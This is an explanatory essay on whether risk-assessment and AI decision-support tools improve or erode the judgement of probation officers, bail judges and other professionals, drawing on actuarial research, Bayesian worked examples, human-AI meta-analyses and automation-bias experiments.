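# Do AI tools strengthen or weaken professional judgement in decisions about risk?

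## What is a risk decision, and what can an AI tool add to it?

A risk decision is a choice someone makes while uncertain about future harm. A judge decides whether an arrested man may go home before his trial. A social worker decides whether a child can stay with her parents, and a psychiatrist decides whether a patient may leave hospital. None of them can know what will happen, but they are still accountable for their choices. Others expect them to exercise professional judgement, meaning to reach a reasoned conclusion about a particular case using their training.

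A growing number of these professionals use decision-support tools, software that supplies information, a score or a recommendation while a human formally takes the decision. Some of these tools are decades old and are essentially points tables. Others use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search or summarise a case file. People disagree about whether such tools make professionals' judgement better or worse. The dispute is easier to follow if we separate estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it, although professionals do both together in practice.

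### The estimate and the decision

A probation officer in England supervises a man on licence, meaning that he is serving the last part of his sentence in the community under conditions. He has stopped turning up to appointments, and a former partner has reported him for threatening her. The officer must decide whether to start a recall, which would return him to prison. The Ministry of Justice's *Recall, Review and Re-Release of Recalled Prisoners Policy Framework* (2026) requires her to start one if the evidence shows that his risk has risen and she judges that the service can no longer manage him safely in the community, even with extra licence conditions or other enforcement action. She does not have to wait for the police to charge him. A senior manager then makes the final decision on her request, and a central team acting for the Secretary of State authorises the recall. For most adults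 on ordinary fixed-length sentences, recall means 56 days in prison.

His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) gives the officer an estimate of the chance that a person will, within two years, commit a seriously harmful offence that ends in a conviction or other formal sanction. The March 2026 version of HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020) gives an average of about 1.6% for people under supervision in the community and starts the "very high" band at 6.9%. If the estimates are accurate, about 93 of every hundred people at the bottom of that band will go two years without any such sanction.

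Whether a 6.9% risk justifies recalling someone to prison depends on how bad the offence would be compared with a needless recall. Suppose, for simplicity, that recall would certainly prevent the offence. Let *p* be the probability of the offence, *H* the harm it would do, and *C* the harm of imprisoning someone who would not have offended. Recall is then worth it when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. At 6.9%, that means the offence must be at least 13.5 times as bad as a needless recall. Many people would say that a rape or a near-fatal stabbing is easily that bad. Someone who has watched a man lose his flat, his job and contact with his children over eight weeks in custody might hesitate. No improvement in the predictor would settle their disagreement, because it is about *H* and *C*.

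The simplification also leaves out how much difference recall would make compared with, say, a curfew or more frequent appointments. The officer needs to know this because the score covers two years and the recall lasts 56 days. A risk score estimates how likely the offence is, but not how much any particular response would help.

*Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice by the Leuven researchers Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi (2026), draws the same distinction for the courts. It treats the point at which a probability becomes "high risk" as a normative choice, not an empirical one. Lowering the threshold puts more harmless people in the high-risk group, while raising it leaves more dangerous people out. Judges may also sentence for deterrence or retribution, and neither is a prediction about the defendant.

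### Three ways to assess a risk

The Australian Psychological Society distinguishes three ways to estimate risk. In unstructured judgement, a practitioner forms an opinion from what she knows about the person. Actuarial scoring mechanically places the person in a risk category using a fixed list of factors, each with an established statistical link to the outcome. Structured professional judgement lies between the two. The practitioner works through a set instrument that directs her attention to the factors that matter, then reaches her own conclusion.

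Probation services relied on unstructured judgement from about 1900 into the 1970s. HM Inspectorate of Probation, which inspects the service in England and Wales, describes its predictive value as relatively poor, with bias and inconsistency between practitioners. Structured tools have predicted reoffending better, and the Inspectorate reports that this holds even for most of the rare and very harmful offences. But most actuarial scales do not indicate what the next offence might be, how serious it might be or how soon it might happen, and they do not predict a person's risk after treatment.

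HMPPS therefore asks its staff to combine the methods. They start from the actuarial scores, then consider what raises or lowers the risk in this case, then how immediate the danger is, and finally assign one of four risk levels. Staff do much of this through the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which England and Wales have used since the early 2000s. A practitioner fills in a structured questionnaire, and actuarial predictors run on the answers, so OASys belongs to two of the three categories. The best-known American tools are more purely actuarial. They include the Public Safety Assessment, which courts use at bail hearings, and COMPAS, a commercial product that became notorious in arguments about racial bias.

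People disagree about whether any of this is artificial intelligence, even when they are describing the same system. *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes OASys as using machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, July 2026), a paper for the Inspectorate, states that OASys does not incorporate AI. HMPPS guidance defines actuarial instruments as using "statistical or machine learning algorithms", which is consistent with either description.

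Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most deployed risk tools use old statistical methods. The weights in the Public Safety Assessment seem to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up. The maker of COMPAS discloses little, but attempts to reconstruct the tool suggest something close to a weighted sum. They could identify only one deployed machine-learning system. Pennsylvania's parole board used a "random forest", which pools the predictions of many decision trees. One likely reason machine learning is rare is that the tools have so few inputs. It helps most with images, sound or text, while a criminal risk tool typically has age, record, pending charges and perhaps employment. In simulations, the newer methods have sometimes outperformed the older ones and sometimes not.

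Whether a tool is labelled AI matters less for professional judgement than one might think, because an officer can defer to a points table as readily as to a neural network.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the American initiative that supports courts in using it, publishes the whole calculation. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that staff record nine factors, nearly all from the person's criminal record. Different selections of these factors, two of them in combined form, produce three scores.

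| Factor | Failure to appear in court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | ✓ | |
| Current offence is violent | | | ✓ |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | | | ✓ |
| Another charge pending at time of arrest | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | | ✓ | |
| Prior felony conviction | | ✓ | |
| Prior conviction of either kind | ✓ | | ✓ |
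| Prior violent conviction | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Missed a hearing in the past two years | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Missed a hearing longer ago | ✓ | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | ✓ | |

Each factor is worth points according to how strongly it is correlated with the outcome. Staff add up the points and convert the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6, with lower numbers meaning a better chance of success. The third total becomes a yes-or-no "violence flag". A person could do the sum on paper. The outcome in the second and third columns is arrest, which depends on where the police are looking as well as what the person does.

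APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* states that the PSA on its own recommends neither release nor detention. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and other local officials draw up a separate grid, which assigns a presumptive level of supervision to each pair of scores. In APPR's version, the grid applies only once a judge has decided to release the defendant.

The guide gives the example of a person with no record who is charged with first-degree violence. The PSA score will be very low, because most of the points come from past convictions and missed hearings, and under the grid alone this person would be released with few conditions or none. Many jurisdictions therefore add a rule that for certain serious charges the judge should consider a higher level of supervision, whatever the score. That rule is a policy decision, and a neighbouring county could make a different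 one for the same scores.

Dane County in Wisconsin went further than supervision levels. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the county's system and reports a randomised trial of it. A fixed formula combines the three scores with other information, including the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour by people on release. It then recommends either cash bail, which requires the person to deposit a set sum to go free, or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

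The Dane County system produces three kinds of output. The list of prior convictions and missed hearings is information. The 4 out of 6 for failure to appear is a score, an estimate of likelihood on a scale. "Cash bail" is a recommendation, because it names an action. A judge who has only the information must still estimate the risk and weigh the possible errors. With a score, she only has to weigh the errors. A recommendation covers both tasks, because the officials who wrote the formula have already decided how many harmless people it is worth burdening to stop one who would abscond. She may depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. But if she follows it, she adopts the officials' values along with the prediction, perhaps without noticing.

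### Three questions about any tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a way to think about what such a tool could add for a professional who has the same file. Let *Y* be what eventually happens, such as a new offence. The tool predicts *Y* from recorded facts, *X*, such as age, charges and previous convictions. The human has *X* too, and also *U*, the facts that never enter the tool's data. Their examples of *U* are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. In the recall case, *U* might be what the officer noticed on a home visit. Other writers call *U* private information. But the human prediction also contains noise, ε, from things that carry little or no information about the future, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. In symbols, the tool's prediction is *f*(*X*) and the human's is *g*(*X*, *U*, ε).

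The hope in combining human and tool is that the tool will handle *X* consistently while the human contributes *U*. But the human cannot easily tell *U* from ε. A judge who reads remorse in a defendant's face may have learned something real, or may be responding to a good actor. In the probation guidance, HMPPS reports that overriding actuarial scores in domestic abuse cases usually makes predictions of reoffending *less* accurate, even when practitioners know of abuse that the scores leave out because it never led to a formal sanction. It attributes this to practitioners weighing the extra facts differently from one another. The research counts only proven reoffending, so it leaves out abuse that stays hidden. Even so, practitioners can evidently have more facts than the score includes and still predict less accurately.

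Three questions follow from this framework. Is the tool accurate? Is it more accurate than the human? Does the human decide better with it than without it?

The share of predictions a tool gets right can be misleading. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore prefer the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. In a review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six American pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, scored between 0.64 and 0.73. These tools have real predictive power but still make many errors. The AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people. Few validation studies report calibration, the match between stated probabilities and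 how often the outcomes occur.

An AUC of 0.7 doesn't answer the second question, because the judge might do better or worse on the same people. Answering the second question still leaves the third open. In an invented example, an officer and a tool each give a yes or no on the same 100 cases. The tool gets 75 right, and the officer, working alone, gets 70. They are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 15. They disagree in the other 25, where the tool is right 15 times and the officer 10.

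Suppose the officer now sees the tool's answer before she decides, and reconsiders only where they disagree. If she always defers to the tool, she gets 75 right. If she can tell who is right each time, she gets 85, which is better than either could do alone, a result called complementarity. If she backs the wrong side every time, she gets 60 and would have done better without the tool. The tool's accuracy and its lead over the unaided officer are the same in all three outcomes. The outcomes differ only because of how she handles the 25 disagreements, which no validation study of the tool can measure.

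In the 15 cases where both are wrong, the second opinion matches her own, so it gives her no reason to reconsider. A tool that found an overlooked note in the file might give her one.

### Augmentation or erosion

The optimistic claim, called augmentation, is that a professional decides better with the tool than without it. In the example, that means anything above 70. *Socio-technical AI and the Reform of Recidivism Prediction* makes this claim for FAIR-PReSONS, a project that is building a reoffending predictor with data from Greece, Portugal and Bulgaria. It says such tools can help judges "identify blind spots" and should enhance their autonomy without replacing it. The developers are describing their own product, and the article reports no test of whether judges find their blind spots.

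Writing for the Brookings Institution in 2020, Alex Chohlas-Wood cited a simulation from a jurisdiction where some judges released about half of defendants and others almost 90%. A checklist with two items, age and past failures to appear, would have made decisions more consistent and detained 30% fewer people, with no corresponding rise in misconduct. This result bears on the second question but not the third, because the simulation assumed that the checklist determined release, and real judges can ignore it.

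The opposing claim is that AI tools erode judgement, because professionals come to defer to the tool, stop looking for themselves, and in time lose the ability to do so. Three terms recur in the argument. Overreliance is following a tool's output when it is wrong, as the officer does if she defers to the tool in the 10 disagreements where she was right. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, as she does if she keeps to her own view in the other 15. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself.

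Automation bias can do damage that the arithmetic above leaves out. The officer in the example got 70 cases right on her own because she had read each file and met each man. If she looks at the score first and then skims the file, she may no longer form an independent judgement, and would then miss the 10 cases in which she could have corrected the tool.

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues fear a similar problem in probation, especially where caseloads are heavy. They add that practitioners may have a reason to follow a tool that has little to do with trusting it, because departing from its output in a high-risk case may expose them to blame if things go wrong. They also note that probation decisions affect a person's liberty, family life, employment and long-term prospects, and that someone who cannot learn how a score was produced will struggle to contest it. The practitioner, too, may have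 to defend an output that she cannot fully explain.

They acknowledge that the uses of AI they worried about had not yet begun. In July 2026 the probation service of England and Wales used AI only for administrative work. Officers could use a language-model search to find relevant notes in the case management system even when the wording or spelling differed from their query, and a transcription tool wrote up their meetings. In the terms used above, these tools supply information. An officer considering a recall also had the actuarial predictors, but no AI system gave her a recommendation.

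The Ministry of Justice planned to replace OASys during 2026 with a new assessment system, which it expected to support further uses of AI. An independent review of sentencing had already proposed using AI to assess whether a person is suitable for a community sentence, based on their behaviour patterns and compliance history. It also proposed an assistant that would predict breaches.

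## How can a tool's information improve a professional's decision?

The case for giving professionals a tool starts with how they use the facts they already have. Bail judges claim to weigh charges, record, employment and local ties. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges, and records from two British courts showed the same pattern. In asylum and immigration cases, researchers have found extreme differences between judges' decisions even where courts assign cases at random, so an applicant's chances depend heavily on which judge hears the case.

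A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, and a lurid detail in the police report counts for no more than its assigned weight. But it can only use what someone has recorded. Augmentation would mean combining this consistency with what the professional has noticed herself.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a trained person or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same information and only a few outcomes are possible. His earliest evidence was a 1928 parole study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who counted how many of 21 factors were in each prisoner's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.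 Among the men whom one prison psychiatrist expected to violate parole, 30% did so, compared with 51% for another psychiatrist and 51% for Burgess's count. The count only matched the better psychiatrist, but it gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists were undecided about many.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was about as large as 60% right against 50%. By that standard, the formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. The eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing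 obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference.

In most of these studies, the experts had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades using test scores, personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The formula used one aptitude score and the student's high school grades. Its predictions were as accurate as the counsellors' for women and more accurate for men.

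These studies cover many kinds of prediction, and most of them are old. More recent research on offending has found similar results. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgements. They found that risk tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did, even after they allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

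Recht argues that the formula wins "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to score predictions on average. Anyone predicting only from recorded facts has to give the same probability, *p*, to everyone whose recorded facts are identical. If a share *q* of such a group goes on to offend, and the score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the group's average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Lower scores are better, and the average is lowest when *p* = *q*, so the best possible forecast is the group's actual rate of offending. A formula built on past cases estimates that rate, and someone who studies the same facts with great insight can match it but not beat it.

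The proof depends on the future resembling the past. Recht points out that statistical rules go out of date, and that medical risk assessments can stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their value within years. The proof also depends on both sides having the same facts. Meehl's example of an exception was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted this, but he wanted someone to count how often experts were right when they believed they had found such an exception, as the college counsellors presumably often did.

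### Adding one fact to a label

Most private information is much weaker evidence than a broken leg, so it should shift the estimate without replacing it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift.

In an invented district, 20% of arrested people would commit an offence if released (the base rate). A tool labels 60% of those who would offend "high risk" (its sensitivity) and does not label 75% of those who would not (its specificity). Out of 1,000 arrested people, 200 would offend, and the tool labels 120 of them. It also labels 200 of the 800 who would not offend. So 120 of the 320 people labelled "high risk", or 37.5%, would offend.

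The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The label is 60/25 = 2.4 times as common among people who would offend as among people who would not. This is its likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the original odds times the likelihood ratio, or 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it is again 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%.

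Suppose an officer interviews a man with this label and learns that his sister has taken him in and will drive him to court. If such support is half as common among people who go on to offend as among those who don't (a likelihood ratio of 0.5), the odds that he will offend halve to 0.3, and the risk falls to about 23%.

Whether 23% is low enough for release depends on how harmful each error would be. If *H* is the harm of the offence and *C* is the harm of a needless detention, the earlier rule for recall, *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, favours detention when *p* is greater than *C*/(*H* + *C*). If the offence counts as 7 units of harm and a needless detention as 3, the threshold is 3/10, or 30%, so 23% is low enough for release.

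The officer should therefore release the man, given everything she knows. If she replaces her own information with the label, she puts his risk at 37.5% and detains him. Without the tool, she would put it at 11% and release him. The label gives her real evidence, but her decision gets worse because she ignores the other evidence she has.

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues suggest in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that people who rely too much on a tool are often neglecting the base rate. An officer who unthinkingly starts from even odds would take the label to mean a risk of 71%. Another might mistake the tool's sensitivity of 60% for this man's chance of offending. This is a theoretical proposal, but both mistakes are easy to make when the tool gives a label without a probability.

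Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, among people who would offend, the fact is as common with the label as without it, and the same is true among people who would not. Suppose the man's steady job impresses the officer, but the score already gives employment its full weight. The job then adds little, and the right estimate stays near 37.5%. If she halves the odds because of the job anyway, she gets 23% and releases a man she should have detained by her own values. Double counting can also overstate the risk. If the score already includes an old conviction with a ratio of 2 and she counts it again, her estimate rises from 37.5% to 55%.

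To avoid this, a judge has to know what went into the score. All nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment are public, so she can check that employment is not among them. The developer of COMPAS discloses much less about what goes into its scores.

### When information can change a decision

Information helps a decision-maker only if some possible result would change her choice. In the example, people with the label have a 37.5% risk and people without it have a risk of just under 12%. With or without the label, an official whose threshold for detention is 40% will release everyone, and one whose threshold is 10% will detain everyone. Both learn something true about the defendant, but the tool is useful only to officials whose thresholds lie between 12% and 37.5%.

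We can work out how useful it is for those officials. We keep the 30% threshold and assume that 30% of people who would offend have family support like the sister's, compared with 60% of people who would not. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people when the officer correctly uses different parts of the evidence.

| Evidence used | People detained | Needless detentions | Offences not prevented | Total harm |
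|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0 | 0 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Family support | 460 | 320 | 60 | 1,380 |
| Label | 320 | 200 | 80 | 1,160 |
| Label and family support | 164 | 80 | 116 | 1,052 |

Her private information reduces the harm by only 20 units when used alone, but by 108 when added to the label, because it identifies the people with the label whom she can safely release. This complementarity is the best argument for keeping a human with private information in the decision. The bottom row has 36 more offences than the row above it, but 120 fewer needless detentions. It has less total harm only because of how the officer weighs the two, and someone who gave offences more weight might prefer to use the label alone.

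A professional's extra information should matter most near the threshold for a decision, where a small shift can change the outcome. Zhiqiang Zhang, Pengyi Shi and Amy Ward simulated human review of an algorithm's admissions to Adult Redeploy Illinois, a programme that diverts people from prison. Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* reports that review helped most where the algorithm was least certain whether to admit someone. Even though the simulation assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, correcting one case could cause an error in another, because rejecting an unsuitable candidate opens a place for the next person on a list that may be in the wrong order.

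### How accurate the tools are

The invented label is about as accurate as the real tools. The AUC of a yes-or-no label is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.675 here. The six American pretrial tools discussed earlier had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of nine sentencing tools, whose AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks a random person who offended as lower risk than a random person who did not about three times in ten.

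An official cannot tell from an AUC whether someone's risk is above her threshold. Suppose a neighbouring district adopts the same label, but only 5% of people arrested there would offend. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so does the AUC. But the risk for someone with the label is 11% there, not 37.5%, so an official with a 30% threshold should not detain anyone because of the label.

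An official can compare an estimate directly with her threshold for detention only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of people given an estimate of 10% go on to offend. If the tool's makers calibrated it where offending was more common, its estimates will be too high for her district and she will detain too many people, even if it ranks them well by risk.

### New York's bail decisions

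In a well-known 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tried to measure how far better predictions could improve bail decisions in New York City. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and asked what would have happened if its predictions had determined who was released.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is meant to improve. A judge may have jailed a man for something that never reached the data, such as a threat he made in the courtroom. Assuming that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record then makes him look safer than he was.

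Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem because New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Imagine a lenient judge who releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one who releases 80. They see similar people, so the strict judge's extra ten detainees come from a group much like the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record. The researchers could let the model choose ten more of the 90 to jail, see what those ten had actually done, and compare the result with the strict judge's choices. Using this kind of comparison, they found that strict judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48% as many people. ("Crime" here mostly means failing to return to court.)

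To estimate the effect of letting the model rank every case, they also had to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. They tried a range of assumptions, up to the worst case, in which every jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Across that range, the model would have cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by 18.5% to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities.

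The study also suggests that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, the most vivid fact before them. They tended to release high-risk people whose charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

The judges were also inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate them, and ranking defendants by its predictions reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. The model reproduced the judges' usual way of weighing the recorded facts, including their mistakes about the charge, but not their private information or their inconsistency from case to case. Since the rankings did better without either, the inconsistency was apparently doing more harm than the private information was doing good.

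I don't think this shows that courts should let a model decide bail. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction errors. Replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's where those errors occurred was a clear improvement, but whether it helped to replace every decision depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

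Not every deployed tool is as good as the researchers' model. In Dane County, the recommendations based on the Public Safety Assessment contained more errors than the judges' decisions and were needlessly harsh. The New York gains come from a simulation that assumes the model's ranking decides who is released, so they don't show what a judge would do with the ranking.

### When people and AI work together

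In the worked example, the officer did best by combining the label with her own information. In experiments, combining human and AI judgement usually works less well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

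On average in these experiments, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is augmentation. But they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments don't support complementarity. The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) for tasks with a fixed set of options, which include most risk decisions.

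That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers got both results with the same set-up. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In a test of identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

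Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, unlike people who are bad at it. That seems plausible to me, but it is a guess they made after seeing the results. Predicting reoffending looks more like the hotel reviews. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people predicted better with an algorithm's advice than without it but still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

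The meta-analysis doesn't settle how well probation officers or judges would do with AI tools, because its results vary widely between experiments, many participants were online workers, and it predates today's models. In the hotel and bird tasks, people and AI had the same text or picture, so neither had information the other lacked. A professional who has met the defendant might do better than these participants, although the college counsellors had met their students too.

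In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task in advance between the AI and the person. Their results were slightly positive, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of dividing the work, a Swedish randomised trial in breast screening. Two radiologists usually read every scan. The trial assigned 105,915 women either to this double reading or to screening in which AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and to help with detection (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

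Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. So radiologists found more cancers with AI without raising more false alarms. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This result was enough to show that screening with AI was no worse than standard double reading, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

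This is good evidence for augmentation, but it doesn't test complementarity, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. Errors are also easier to learn from in screening than in bail decisions. Many of the cancers that radiologists miss show up later as interval cancers, but when a man is jailed before trial, no one can observe whether he would have come back to court.

If AI alone is much better than the professional, the hotel reviews suggest that involving her could make decisions less accurate. But she may still have something to contribute. A diagnostic system working from a patient's notes has only what someone has recorded, while a doctor who has known the patient for years may guess that he is hiding how much he drinks. Even when the diagnosis is correct, whether a frail man should have the operation depends on what he is willing to risk.

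As in the earlier example of 100 cases, she can improve on the AI's diagnoses without being more accurate overall, as long as she is right more often than the AI when she overrules it. Professionals often aren't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when overriding it.

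## Why do professionals follow a tool that is wrong?

Most of the bail judges who overruled the algorithm would have done better to follow it. A professional who never overrules her tool has the opposite problem, because she repeats every mistake it makes, often when her file already contains the facts that would correct it.

A professional who relies on a tool can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a probation officer might recall a probationer because of a score inflated by another man's assault conviction, which a clerk typed into the record by mistake, even though court papers in the file show the error. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it. A search of the case notes could fail to find a former partner's report of a threat, and the officer might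 take the empty result to mean that nothing happened. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no output to question.

### Errors in the cockpit

Much of the early research on these errors comes from aviation, where computers had taken over many of the pilot's monitoring tasks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

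Skitka writes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

Over all 100 events in Skitka and colleagues' experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 on average and students without it to 83.7. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that the students without the aid outperformed the others, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid got about 11 more events right among the 88 it handled properly and about six fewer among the 12 it did not. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on roughly one event in five. So the best-known demonstration of automation bias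 is also a case of augmentation, and which of the two matters more depends on how often the tool fails and how serious each failure is.

The students were novices, but pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire they could check. Almost all of them shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards, the pilots wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

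### Effort and attention

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 papers, selected from 13,821, with a focus on healthcare. Wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. People's susceptibility varied with their trust, confidence and experience, and with workload, time pressure and task complexity. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) revisited the question for newer AI systems, using 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. It confirmed that trust and complexity matter, but found some of the older explanations weaker or more complicated.

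The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. The aid in the flight simulator gave 94 prompts, of which 88 were right, so a student who checked them all would have found about 15 correct prompts for every wrong one. A better tool makes checking even less rewarding. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and its wary user catches 15 of the errors, so five get through. If its replacement is wrong in only 10 cases, but she has relaxed and catches only two of the errors, eight get through.

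Skipping a check can be sensible if the likely harm is smaller than the effort. But the students only had to glance at a gauge. A probation officer might have to spend an afternoon reading case notes, and if she doesn't, any harm falls on the man she recalls to prison rather than on her.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute the errors mainly to attention. They argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, though researchers had usually treated the two separately. Complacency arises when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for her attention. She looks less often at the task the machine seems to be handling, and so misses its failures.

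A person who follows a wrong prompt may never have checked the contrary evidence. She may have looked at it without taking it in, as people miss typos when they reread their own writing. Or she may have understood it but given it too little weight. An audit log showing that an officer opened the relevant document would rule out only the first explanation.

Divided attention does not fully explain Skitka's results. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, though they should have if the aid had freed them to concentrate on the joystick. They did not find the session easier either. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Romeo and Conti take as a starting point, found automation bias in people with only one task to do. Mental load seemed to matter more than the number of tasks, and a large part of that load was the difficulty of verifying the output.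 This explanation fits professional work on risk better than divided attention does. An officer reading a single file without distraction may still have no practical way to check a score based on twenty years of records.

### Believing the machine knows better

People also follow tools because they think machines are more objective or more capable than they are. To isolate this cause, Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos kept the advice the same and changed only its apparent source in an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers, described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some teachers that a fellow teacher had given the grade, and others that an AI system had.

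Teachers who thought the grade came from AI were substantially less likely than the other group to correct it when it was too harsh, but the two groups corrected overly generous grades about equally often. The difference on harsh grades widened what Monash Business School calls the grading fairness gap by 22%. Megalokonomou interprets this to mean that people see strictness in a machine as a sign of competence, but don't see leniency that way. A general faith in machines would not explain the result, because it would have made teachers less likely to correct generous grades too.

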